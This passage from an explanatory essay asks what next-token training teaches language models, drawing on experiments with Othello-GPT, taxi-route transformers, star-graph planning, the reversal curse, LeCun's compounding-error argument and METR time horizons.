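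That pattern is striking, but the systems he discusses, such as GPT-4, had also been through post-training. In addition, people who could see and touch things did the compressing when they chose which facts to write down. A predictor benefits from those choices but misses whatever the writers left out, such as how hard to grip an egg.

### A board recovered from a list of moves

None of these arguments can establish what training produces. To check whether a predictor has learned anything about the world behind its data, researchers need a world small enough to describe completely. Li and colleagues chose Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

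The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Nothing in the data indicated that C4 was next to B4, or that there was a board at all. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction for a new game was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

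The researchers then used probes to look for the board inside Othello-GPT. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Here, the probe used the activity at some point in a game to classify each square as empty, black or white. It misclassified about 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% in an untrained copy of the network, so training must have added most of the information.

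A network can contain information that it never uses, so Li and colleagues tested whether changing the information would change the network's predictions. They altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 if they had stayed the same. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Memorised games can't explain that result, because no game contains those boards.

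A powerful probe might be partly reconstructing the board rather than reading it from the network. This worry was reasonable at first, because Li and colleagues' linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity, misclassified more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that those probes used the wrong labels. They classified discs by colour, but Othello-GPT represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time. Adding a single list of numbers to the network's activity was enough to change which player a disc belonged to in its representation of the board.

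The result holds across several networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned very similar features.

The Gradient's essay gives two reasons not to generalize from Othello to ordinary language. The moves of an Othello game completely determine the position, but no description completely determines the state of the physical world. People can also play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. These differences limit what the experiment can show about the physical world, but they don't affect the conclusion that a network can learn about something it never observes when that helps it predict what it does observe.

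Spiegel also objects that Othello-GPT uses rules that don't always hold. One such rule treats square B4 as empty if the token for B4 hasn't appeared before the token for A4. Nanda and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of a game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appears, perhaps because few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected. The network seems to use both an internal board and a set of shortcuts.

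### Learning Manhattan from taxi rides

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) doubted that legal moves and accurate probes were enough to show that a model had learned how its world worked. They trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave the starting point, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on slight variations of those routes, and a third on random routes.

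All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases. Given a new starting point and destination, the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the models recognised the same place when they reached it by different routes. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination can take the same onward journeys, however they got there. The test compares the continuations a model allows after each route and gives a score of 1 if they match. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on slightly varied routes scored 0.05, and the one trained on random rides scored 0.50. The map the researchers drew from the random-ride model's rides contained streets labelled northwest that ran east,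 and others that would have needed flyovers.

This could matter a lot when a ride included detours. When each step had a 1% chance that a random legal turn would replace the model's choice, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of rides would have included a detour. This rough estimate suggests that nearly every detour ruined the route. The model trained on random rides did much better, with 74% of its routes valid even when random turns replaced three-quarters of its choices.

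For two years this was among the best evidence that a predictor can appear to know a world when it doesn't. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the models' internals and reached a more complicated conclusion. They found an accurate map in the model trained on random rides. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They could also read off the next intersection for 89% of the moves they tested.

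The model also uses this map to choose its moves. The researchers changed its internal position to an intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then made the move that would be right from the new intersection. It never made that move without the change, and made it only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead. They also found an internal representation of the destination's direction. Without it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

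The model failed because it lost track of its position on the map. More than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the network's internal space, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the true position weakens on long rides that are still far from the destination, which are rare in the training data. Another intersection's pattern can then become stronger, and the model makes a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at its actual position. When Beckmann and colleagues boosted the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and successful detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

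Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion holds for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the model trained on varied routes. The earlier probe scored above 90% for these models, but it averaged over all the positions in the test rides instead of checking each intersection. The shortest-route model had the worst map but was excellent at finding the shortest route as long as nobody interfered.

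The training data probably explains much of this difference. Random rides go almost everywhere, and a model can predict them well only if it knows which streets leave each intersection. Shortest routes use a small share of the possible turns. The random dataset was also much larger (91 million rides compared with 2.9 million), but 31 million varied shortest routes didn't produce a good map either. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. A model trained on random games recognised equivalent positions and coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games, in which players avoid most legal moves, did neither well. Writers also have purposes and leave things out, and it is hard to know whether the web as a whole is more like the random rides or the shortest ones.

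### Orbits without gravity

A later study asked whether predicting the movements of planets would lead a model to gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would be next. They then gave it a little further training on a new task, which was to state the force acting on a planet. Under Newton's law, that force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

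F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

The model's answers didn't follow this law. The researchers looked for a formula that did fit them, but the one they found made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits decades before Newton explained those shapes. A planet that has followed an ellipse so far will keep following it, so a predictor can do well without representing any force. The toaster argument is partly right here, because the model was scored on predicting positions and learned methods that were good for that. Training on data in which the same law produced many different kinds of motion might favor learning the law itself, but training on a collection of regular orbits does little to encourage it.

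The taxi result is a reason for some caution about the orbit result. Vafa and his co-authors inferred what the orbit model had learned from its answers on a new task, and a model can answer badly even when it has learned something better. They also found that sequence models tend to lump together situations that allow the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi model, alongside its accurate map. The grouping even helped, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still make a legal next turn.

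### Rhymes and line breaks

Researchers can trace how a large language model performs particular tasks, though they can't check it against a complete map of its world. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity for "rabbit" before Claude began the second line, although they had expected it to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

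As with Othello, the researchers tested this by changing the model's internal activity. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The planned word had affected the words leading up to it. This makes sense for a predictor, which will continue rhyming verse better if it works out the likely rhyme early.

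The line-break study is a clearer case of predicting text. The text never states the width of the page, a small fact about the world behind the words, so a model has to infer it from where earlier lines ended. Astral Codex Ten explains why Claude uses spiral curves to count the characters in a line. A separate internal feature for each position would take 100 features for a line of 100 characters. A single number that grew with each character would take only one, but the network can't reliably distinguish such fine differences or compare two such numbers directly. The spiral curves use six dimensions, which is a workable compromise.

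Anthropic's poetry result may partly reflect Claude's post-training, and neither study shows that Claude knows what a rabbit is like. But both show that the method inside a predictor can be quite unlike guessing from the last few words. Nobody could have found this out by chatting with Claude, since asking it how it counts characters would not reveal the spirals.

### The same answer by different methods

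Success on a task shows that a system had some method that worked, but it usually reveals little about which one. A system that understood arithmetic would pass an arithmetic test, but so might a system that had seen the answers. Roitblat identifies inferring understanding from success as the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

His example is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are cut off. One program might try every arrangement and find that none works. Another might use the fact that each domino covers one light and one dark square, while the missing corners were the same colour, leaving unequal numbers of light and dark squares. Both programs answer "no", but on a much larger board the first would have to start again with far more arrangements, while the second would answer just as quickly.

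Vafa and colleagues give an even simpler example, based on the game Connect 4. Suppose the grid has seven columns and 1,000 rows, players drop discs until it is full, and a model has to predict a legal column. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven ignores the position, but it will still choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are hardly ever full. A model that predicted legal moves perfectly would have to detect when columns were full.

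Language models can show the same gap. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues the same way when they allowed the same seating arrangements. It could find the answer without consistently tracking which arrangements were still possible.

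Melanie Mitchell makes this problem central to her criticism of how people assess AI. In the introduction to an interview with her, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" that works through mechanisms unlike human ones, and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't ask their subjects to explain themselves either. As one cautionary example, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do mathematics by tapping out correct answers with his hoof. He stopped tapping when people's posture changed slightly as he reached the right number, and he couldn't answer correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer.

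That test worked because it separated two explanations that had always led to the same prediction. Detours do this for taxi routes, and a larger board does it for the domino puzzle. But the taxi experiments also show that a failure can be as misleading as a success. The wandering model's illegal turns suggested a garbled map, but the fault was in how it kept track of its position. The best evidence so far comes from both testing a model in situations where the possible methods give different answers and changing its internal activity to see which method it uses. Researchers have done this on language models for only a handful of tasks.

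### Robots and laundry

The sceptics' case should be strongest for physical tasks. The Gradient's essay argued that a general intelligence should be able to solve problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food, and that nobody can reduce these problems to symbols. It also expressed certainty that combining text, images and actions in one large model would not produce human-level ability at such tasks in the near term.

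In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head, and the models controlled it by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and layout.

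OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

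Tests on real robots show the same unevenness and fast improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports on a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, two months earlier. It was the first AI model in this test to tie a knot in a rope and the first to unfold a T-shirt, the latter after 143 failed attempts.

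These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that systems built around language can't act in the physical world. They are much weaker evidence about text alone, because models like these also train on images, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning and coding. In the humanoid test, the models also had images from the robot's camera and could learn from practice. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to systems with data beyond text. The failures do fit the idea that writing leaves a lot out. A melody or a sum is easy to write down, but few people have described exactly how a damp shirt slides off a chair. However, fitting the part onto the cart also takes careful handling, and Astra did it in all ten attempts.

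## What can next-token training fail to learn even when the data demands it?

Missing data can't explain every failure. If training rewards reasoning but doesn't produce it, as some sceptics say, models should sometimes fail even when the data contains everything a task requires. The best-known candidate for such a failure involves a puzzle that Nagarajan and Bachmann designed to be easy to solve but hard to learn by next-token prediction.

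### Finding a route through a star

The puzzle uses a graph, a set of numbered points with connections between some of them. Several separate arms lead outwards from a central point. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, then the numbers of the centre and the goal, which is the point at the end of one arm. It has to write the route from the centre to the goal. For example, if the centre is 7, the arms are 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–0, and the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 5, 1, 8.

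This is easiest to solve backwards. The only connection leading to 8 comes from 1, and the only one leading to 1 comes from 5, which is next to the centre. But the model has to write the route forwards, so it must work all of this out before it writes the 5. After that, it only has to look up the one connection that leads onwards at each step.

During training, the model is given the true earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing, so it already has the 5 when it has to predict the 1 and can find the answer with a single lookup. Nagarajan and Bachmann call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Once a model has learned it, the later points have almost no loss and contribute little more to training. The only step the model still gets wrong is the first, which takes several backward lookups in a row. A model that has learned all but one of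 those lookups still guesses no better than chance, so partial progress gives gradient descent almost no signal.

The researchers trained a large version of GPT-2 on 200,000 of these graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often the model wrote the whole route correctly.

| Arms | Points on the route | Guessing an arm | Standard training | Route written backwards | Earlier answer tokens hidden |
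|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

With standard training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. To check that it was using the shortcut, the researchers chose its first step at random. On graphs with up to ten arms, the model then followed the chosen arm to the end nearly every time, whether or not that arm led to the goal.

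They also trained the model to predict only the first step, so that there were no later steps where it could use the shortcut. With five arms, it was right 18.9% of the time. The first step is therefore hard to learn even without the shortcut. The shortcut makes it harder because the model can use it to predict the later steps, which might otherwise have helped it learn the first.

Writing the route backwards turns every step into a simple lookup. The loss formula and the model stay the same, so GPT-2 was clearly able to learn the necessary lookups. Teacherless training, shown in the last column, keeps the forward order but replaces the earlier answer tokens with dummy tokens, so the model has to work out the whole route from the puzzle alone. GPT-2 learned the points nearest the goal first and worked back to the centre, although the training did not specify this order. But this objective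 is harder to train on. A much smaller transformer solved only the easiest graph this way, and Mamba, a type of network that keeps a running memory of its input, solved none.

### The objective, the architecture and the examples

This experiment is incomplete evidence that training can fail to produce an ability that would lower the loss. GPT-2 fitted most of its training sets perfectly, including the first steps, so it must have memorised them. After that, learning the general method could hardly have lowered the training loss further.

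In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) closed this gap by generating 100 million new graphs throughout training. The standard task remained unlearnable even on graphs with only nine points. On a graph with two arms, guessing the first step adds 1 bit of loss per route. Learning to work backwards would have lowered the loss by that bit every time, but gradient descent didn't find this ability.

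But Frydenlund tried several changes that kept next-token prediction and teacher forcing, and each made at least some small graphs learnable. They included randomly hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens, asking for the route using any point on the arm as the clue instead of always the last one, and mixing graphs of different sizes. Frydenlund's explanation is that these changes give the model easier versions of the same problem. When the clue is only one step from the answer, the model can learn a single backward lookup, then build on that when the clue is further away. Some of the changes left the shortcut available, so removing it isn't essential.

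Frydenlund concludes that the original claim against next-token prediction is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". "Extremely limited" is the safer description because, although the changes show that the objective doesn't make the puzzle impossible to learn, none of them worked reliably as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs had only five arms.

Part of the problem is the architecture. In a standard language model, each position can use information only from earlier positions. If the list of connections is in random order, the model needs different methods depending on which connection comes first. When Frydenlund kept each arm's connections in order but mixed the arms together, models trained the standard way could solve some of the graphs. Other researchers solved small graphs with transformers that can look in both directions. GPT-2 and Mamba both read in one direction, so the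 failure of both models doesn't rule out that restriction as a cause, though Nagarajan and Bachmann took it as evidence that the problem was the objective rather than the architecture.

The difficulty may not be planning. In another experiment, Frydenlund had models list the two ends of every arm before giving the route. They learned to put the arms in order but couldn't match the ends, which only requires following connections and involves no choice. Models learned the task easily when the training examples wrote out the correct arm backwards first, but they didn't discover that order themselves when the examples allowed the points in any order. Text that shows a solution step by step can therefore teach a method that is very hard to learn from finished answers.

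In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) later got next-token training to succeed on a single fixed star with up to 50,000 points. The model memorised each connection separately during training, rather than reading a list of connections in its prompt, and also learned the first steps of three-quarters of the routes. It then predicted the first step of the remaining routes with up to 100% accuracy, even though it had never trained on the later steps of any route.

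The model managed this because its internal representations of points on the same arm had moved close together, so it could choose the first step just by finding the neighbour of the centre that was closest to the goal. The same arrangement formed when the researchers trained only on individual connections, even though a plain table of connections would have fitted that data equally well and, in their small-scale tests, took far fewer training steps to form. In this case, next-token training produced a more useful representation than was needed to minimise the loss. The two star experiments show that a model's success can depend heavily on whether the information is in the prompt or in its parameters.

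### Predicting more than one token

Multi-token prediction is one of many objectives researchers have tried to make a model look further ahead. The model has to predict several coming tokens at each position. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) tested it on a branching version of the puzzle in which earlier answer tokens no longer give away the next one. Without that shortcut, models trained to predict only the next token began to learn planning, but models trained with multi-token prediction still did better. This suggests that predicting further ahead does more than block the shortcut.

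Training a model to predict several tokens at once doesn't always solve the problem. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained small transformers on star-shaped graphs with five arms and five nodes per path. Models that predicted four tokens at once failed, while one that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear scored perfectly. Comparing success rates across these papers can be misleading, because the amount of training data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that some other studies generated fresh graphs for every batch, which makes the task easier than training on the original fixed set of 200,000 examples.

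*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same weakness in tasks with many good answers. One example is a riddle about the kind of shoes spies wear. Whoever made it up had to think of the answer, "sneakers", before writing the question.

In one simplified task, a model trains on groups of three names, two siblings followed by their parent, and then has to produce new groups. The natural method is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. But under teacher forcing, the model sees both siblings before it predicts the parent, so it learns to name the parent they share. It then has to learn separately which second sibling can follow each first one. With 100 parents and 50 children each, the model would need to learn 5,000 links between parents and children to use the natural method, but nearly 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings to use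 the other.

The researchers scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. They fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on this task and on another, finding triangles in a graph. Adding teacherless training to the next-token objective raised Gemma's score nearly fivefold. The models trained only on the next token lost points mostly because they repeated their training data.

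This failure is weaker than the one on the star, because next-token training did learn the tasks. It needed more data than multi-token training, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as the data grows. In a preliminary test on summarising news articles, multi-token training made larger models' summaries only slightly more varied at the same quality, and the difference wasn't always noticeable.

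Nagarajan and Bachmann conjectured in 2024 that the problem would extend to fiction, though they said they hadn't tested this. In their example, a friend turns against the hero and later proves to be a double agent who lost their fight on purpose. The author must have planned the twist before writing the betrayal, but a model that has already read the betrayal can predict the explanation without learning to plan one. Claude's planned "rabbit" rhyme is some evidence against a general inability to plan, though Claude isn't a pure predictor. Verse may also be easier to learn from than a star, whose random numbers give the model no partial credit for a rough plan. The words leading up to a rhyme do give some, because they fit some endings better than others.

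### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported a failure they called the reversal curse. Suppose a model's training text says that the mayor of Ashcombe is Nora Pell, and always names the town first. The model may learn to name the mayor when given the town, but fail to name the town when given the mayor. Many people took this as a sign that language models don't really learn facts. The reversal curse concerns only logically valid reversals. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes, swapping the halves of a sentence doesn't always produce something that follows from it.

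Later work has mostly traced the problem to the order of the training text. Predicting left to right trains the model to produce "Nora Pell" after "Ashcombe", but never "Ashcombe" after "Nora Pell". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that training on one direction leaves the parameters for the other direction at zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models trained on artificial facts did learn how inverse relations work. When the training data included both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical.

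In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared objectives that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. These objectives can fix the reversal curse, but only if the model has to predict the name that would otherwise always come first. Even then, the researchers found little evidence that the model stores a single fact it can use in either direction. Its internal activity looked more like two separate entries, one for each direction.

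If every text about Ashcombe names the town before its mayor, knowing the fact in reverse wouldn't improve any of the model's predictions about the mayor. The loss doesn't reward learning the reverse, so this failure is closer to a toaster's failure to spread jam than to the failure on the star. The result supports the toaster argument on a narrow point, since a person who learned the fact in one direction could usually use it in the other. Web text mentions most well-known facts in both orders, so the effect is probably greatest for obscure ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw the same effect on their largest stars, where the model could find routes only after they trained it on each connection in both directions.

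### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

All these failures happen during training. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has a separate objection to how language models generate text. Generation is autoregressive, meaning that each new token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun supposes that every token has a probability e of leaving the set of possible correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

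P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate e is 1% per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. In posts copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He repeated that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

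Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

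A model that can recover from mistakes can stay on the right track most of the time, however long the text is. Suppose that at each token, it has a 1% chance of going wrong if it is on the right track and a 10% chance of getting back if it isn't. In the long run, it will be on the right track 10/11, or about 91%, of the time. A defender of LeCun could answer that a mistake the model can still correct doesn't take it outside the set of correct answers, so it shouldn't count towards e. That keeps the formula valid, but then nobody can estimate e by counting wrong tokens, and it may be thousands of times smaller than 1%.

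Even without recovery, the formula implies that once a model is accurate, small improvements in accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks it can finish. If e is the error rate per token, the length at which a model succeeds half the time is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e). This is 69 tokens with an error rate of 1%, and 693 with 0.1%.

Compounding errors also can't explain the failure on the star. When Nagarajan and Bachmann gave a model the correct first step and let it write the rest of the route, its accuracy hardly fell, even on routes of 40 points. They argue that a program that checks a model's work and backtracks can help with compounding errors but not with a plan the model never learned. That claim is too strong for a small star. With five arms, a program that retried until a route ended at the goal would need five attempts on average. But if a problem involved ten such choices in a row, and the program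 could check only the end, it would need nearly 10 million.

### How errors behave in practice

The independence assumption is wrong, but dependence between errors can make matters worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as more words came in. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

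The researchers then edited the conversation to vary the number of errors in the model's earlier answers. The more errors those answers contained, the more the model made afterwards. Larger models did better in long conversations without mistakes, but they were just as susceptible to this effect. Someone who has got several sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, so a model that is good at predicting how such a text continues should make more mistakes when its predictions are used as answers.

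Removing the earlier turns from the model's input reduced the problem, so changing how a model generates text can help without further training. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length didn't show the effect at all, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't do more than six. GPT-5, writing out its reasoning, did 2,176. If its errors were independent and never corrected, that would be about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

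Real tasks are messier, and the best data on them comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve programming. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for the version released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But even five hours of programming usually takes many thousands of tokens, and a 1% error rate per token would make success practically impossible.

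At first, METR's data seemed to support a milder form of LeCun's argument. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that the data fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. On that model, an agent that completes half of 12-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 48-hour tasks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now writes that the risk probably falls as an agent gets further into a task, so agents do better on very long tasks than his model predicted.

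Long tasks may also be harder for reasons other than accumulating errors. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a longer task like a stronger chess opponent, and this approach fits the data about as well as a model in which each step could go wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, an AI system that completed half of the two-minute tasks would complete only about one in 33,000 of the 30-minute ones.

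Errors still compound, however. *LEAD* (2026) finds that accuracy falls quickly on puzzles that require long series of simple steps, and that larger models make fewer errors per step but still show this decline. Its remedy starts with dividing the work into smaller parts. An agent has more chances to recover in programming than in such puzzles, because it can run its code, read the error message and fix the fault. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a system in which each fix reveals new problems.

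METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The agents in these tests produce their text one token at a time, so their success counts strongly against LeCun's claim that this way of generating text is doomed. Their success is weaker evidence about next-token training alone, because the agents also went through post-training and had tools for checking their work.

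## Is a predictor limited to the level of the people it learned from?

A model that learns to predict human writing very accurately may seem to have no reason to become more capable than the people who wrote it. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* recalled skilled Google engineers insisting that even huge networks "have to cap out at human-level intelligence", because that is the level of the internet. In *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a blogger describes hearing the same idea at a party. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that people are often confused about how a system trained only to mimic an expert could match the expert, let alone do better.

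A model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match those of real text. If 30% of weak chess players fall into a certain trap, the best possible predictor of their games gives the losing move a probability of 30%. A model that avoided the trap more often would have a higher loss. So a perfect predictor of mediocre games will play mediocre chess when it generates its own games.

This argument is about what a model writes and implies no limit on what the model has to know to predict, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's reply.

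### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In his April 2023 post, he imagined a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. To write the entry "8,633, 89, 97", the page's author only had to pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A predictor is given the 8,633 first and has to work out the 89. It could try dividing by small primes one by one, but if the primes were hundreds of digits long, no known method would find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

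Those entries are hard to predict because they give the result before the numbers it came from. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, pointed out that ordinary text also often describes an outcome before the events that led to it. Yudkowsky also mentions news stories and the results sections of scientific papers, where the writer reports what happened but a predictor would have to foresee it.

Writers also have more time than the model. Someone might spend an hour on a verse for a rap battle, while the model has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers. The first line of a proof may depend on an idea that took its author a week to find, but the model has to give that line a high probability without having a week to work on it.

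Some of Yudkowsky's examples are about mistakes. Anyone can make a spelling mistake, but predicting which one a particular person will make requires knowing a lot about them. An actress can reproduce someone's errors perfectly without being as error-prone as they are. Yudkowsky concluded that predicting text is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking like people.

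### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed that predicting the internet can take more than human intelligence. But he thought the comparison with being human was wrong, because a human brain also predicts its sensory input. A friend of his had analysed data from the particle collider that found the Higgs boson. To predict what appeared on the screen at work, the friend's brain needed a model of vast numbers of particle collisions. Kulveit argued that, without limits on resources, predicting what a person sees and hears is as hard as predicting text. Brains and text predictors differ in their data, architecture and available resources.

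Kulveit's second objection, which matters more for what real models can do, is that the lowest possible loss on a task is very weak evidence of what a trained system will do. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, for example, but they can't. A model with limited capacity has to use it where it most improves predictions, and trying to predict somebody's random slips would usually waste it. For systematic errors, the method that needs the least capacity may be to imitate the reasoning that produces them, in which case the model would be thinking much as the person does.

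Yudkowsky replied that his claim was narrower. He was answering people who say that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text, and he argued that being human is not enough to solve the model's task. He agreed that the model's task is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if both had to be solved perfectly.

His original wording suggested the broader claim, and in a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader accused him of advertising a bold claim but defending only a modest one. Kulveit still called the step "locally invalid" while accepting the conclusion. But the narrower claim is correct and is enough to refute the engineers' argument. The loss keeps falling as a model's predictions improve, even on text that no human could predict as well.

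Real training may not get that far. In the same discussion, Kulveit imagined offering someone $1 million to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, an open problem about the limits of computation. The task is very hard and the reward is high, but the offer doesn't make anyone smarter. Gradient descent differs because it rewards partial progress. In predicting long prime factors, though, there may be almost no partial progress to reward, as with the first step on the star-shaped graphs.

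Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard, but a program can win a third of its games without learning anything, because random guessing does as well. Christiano expected a predictor to become much smarter than people in the limit, but he thought the difficulty of perfect prediction was weak evidence about the abilities of a model nowhere near it.

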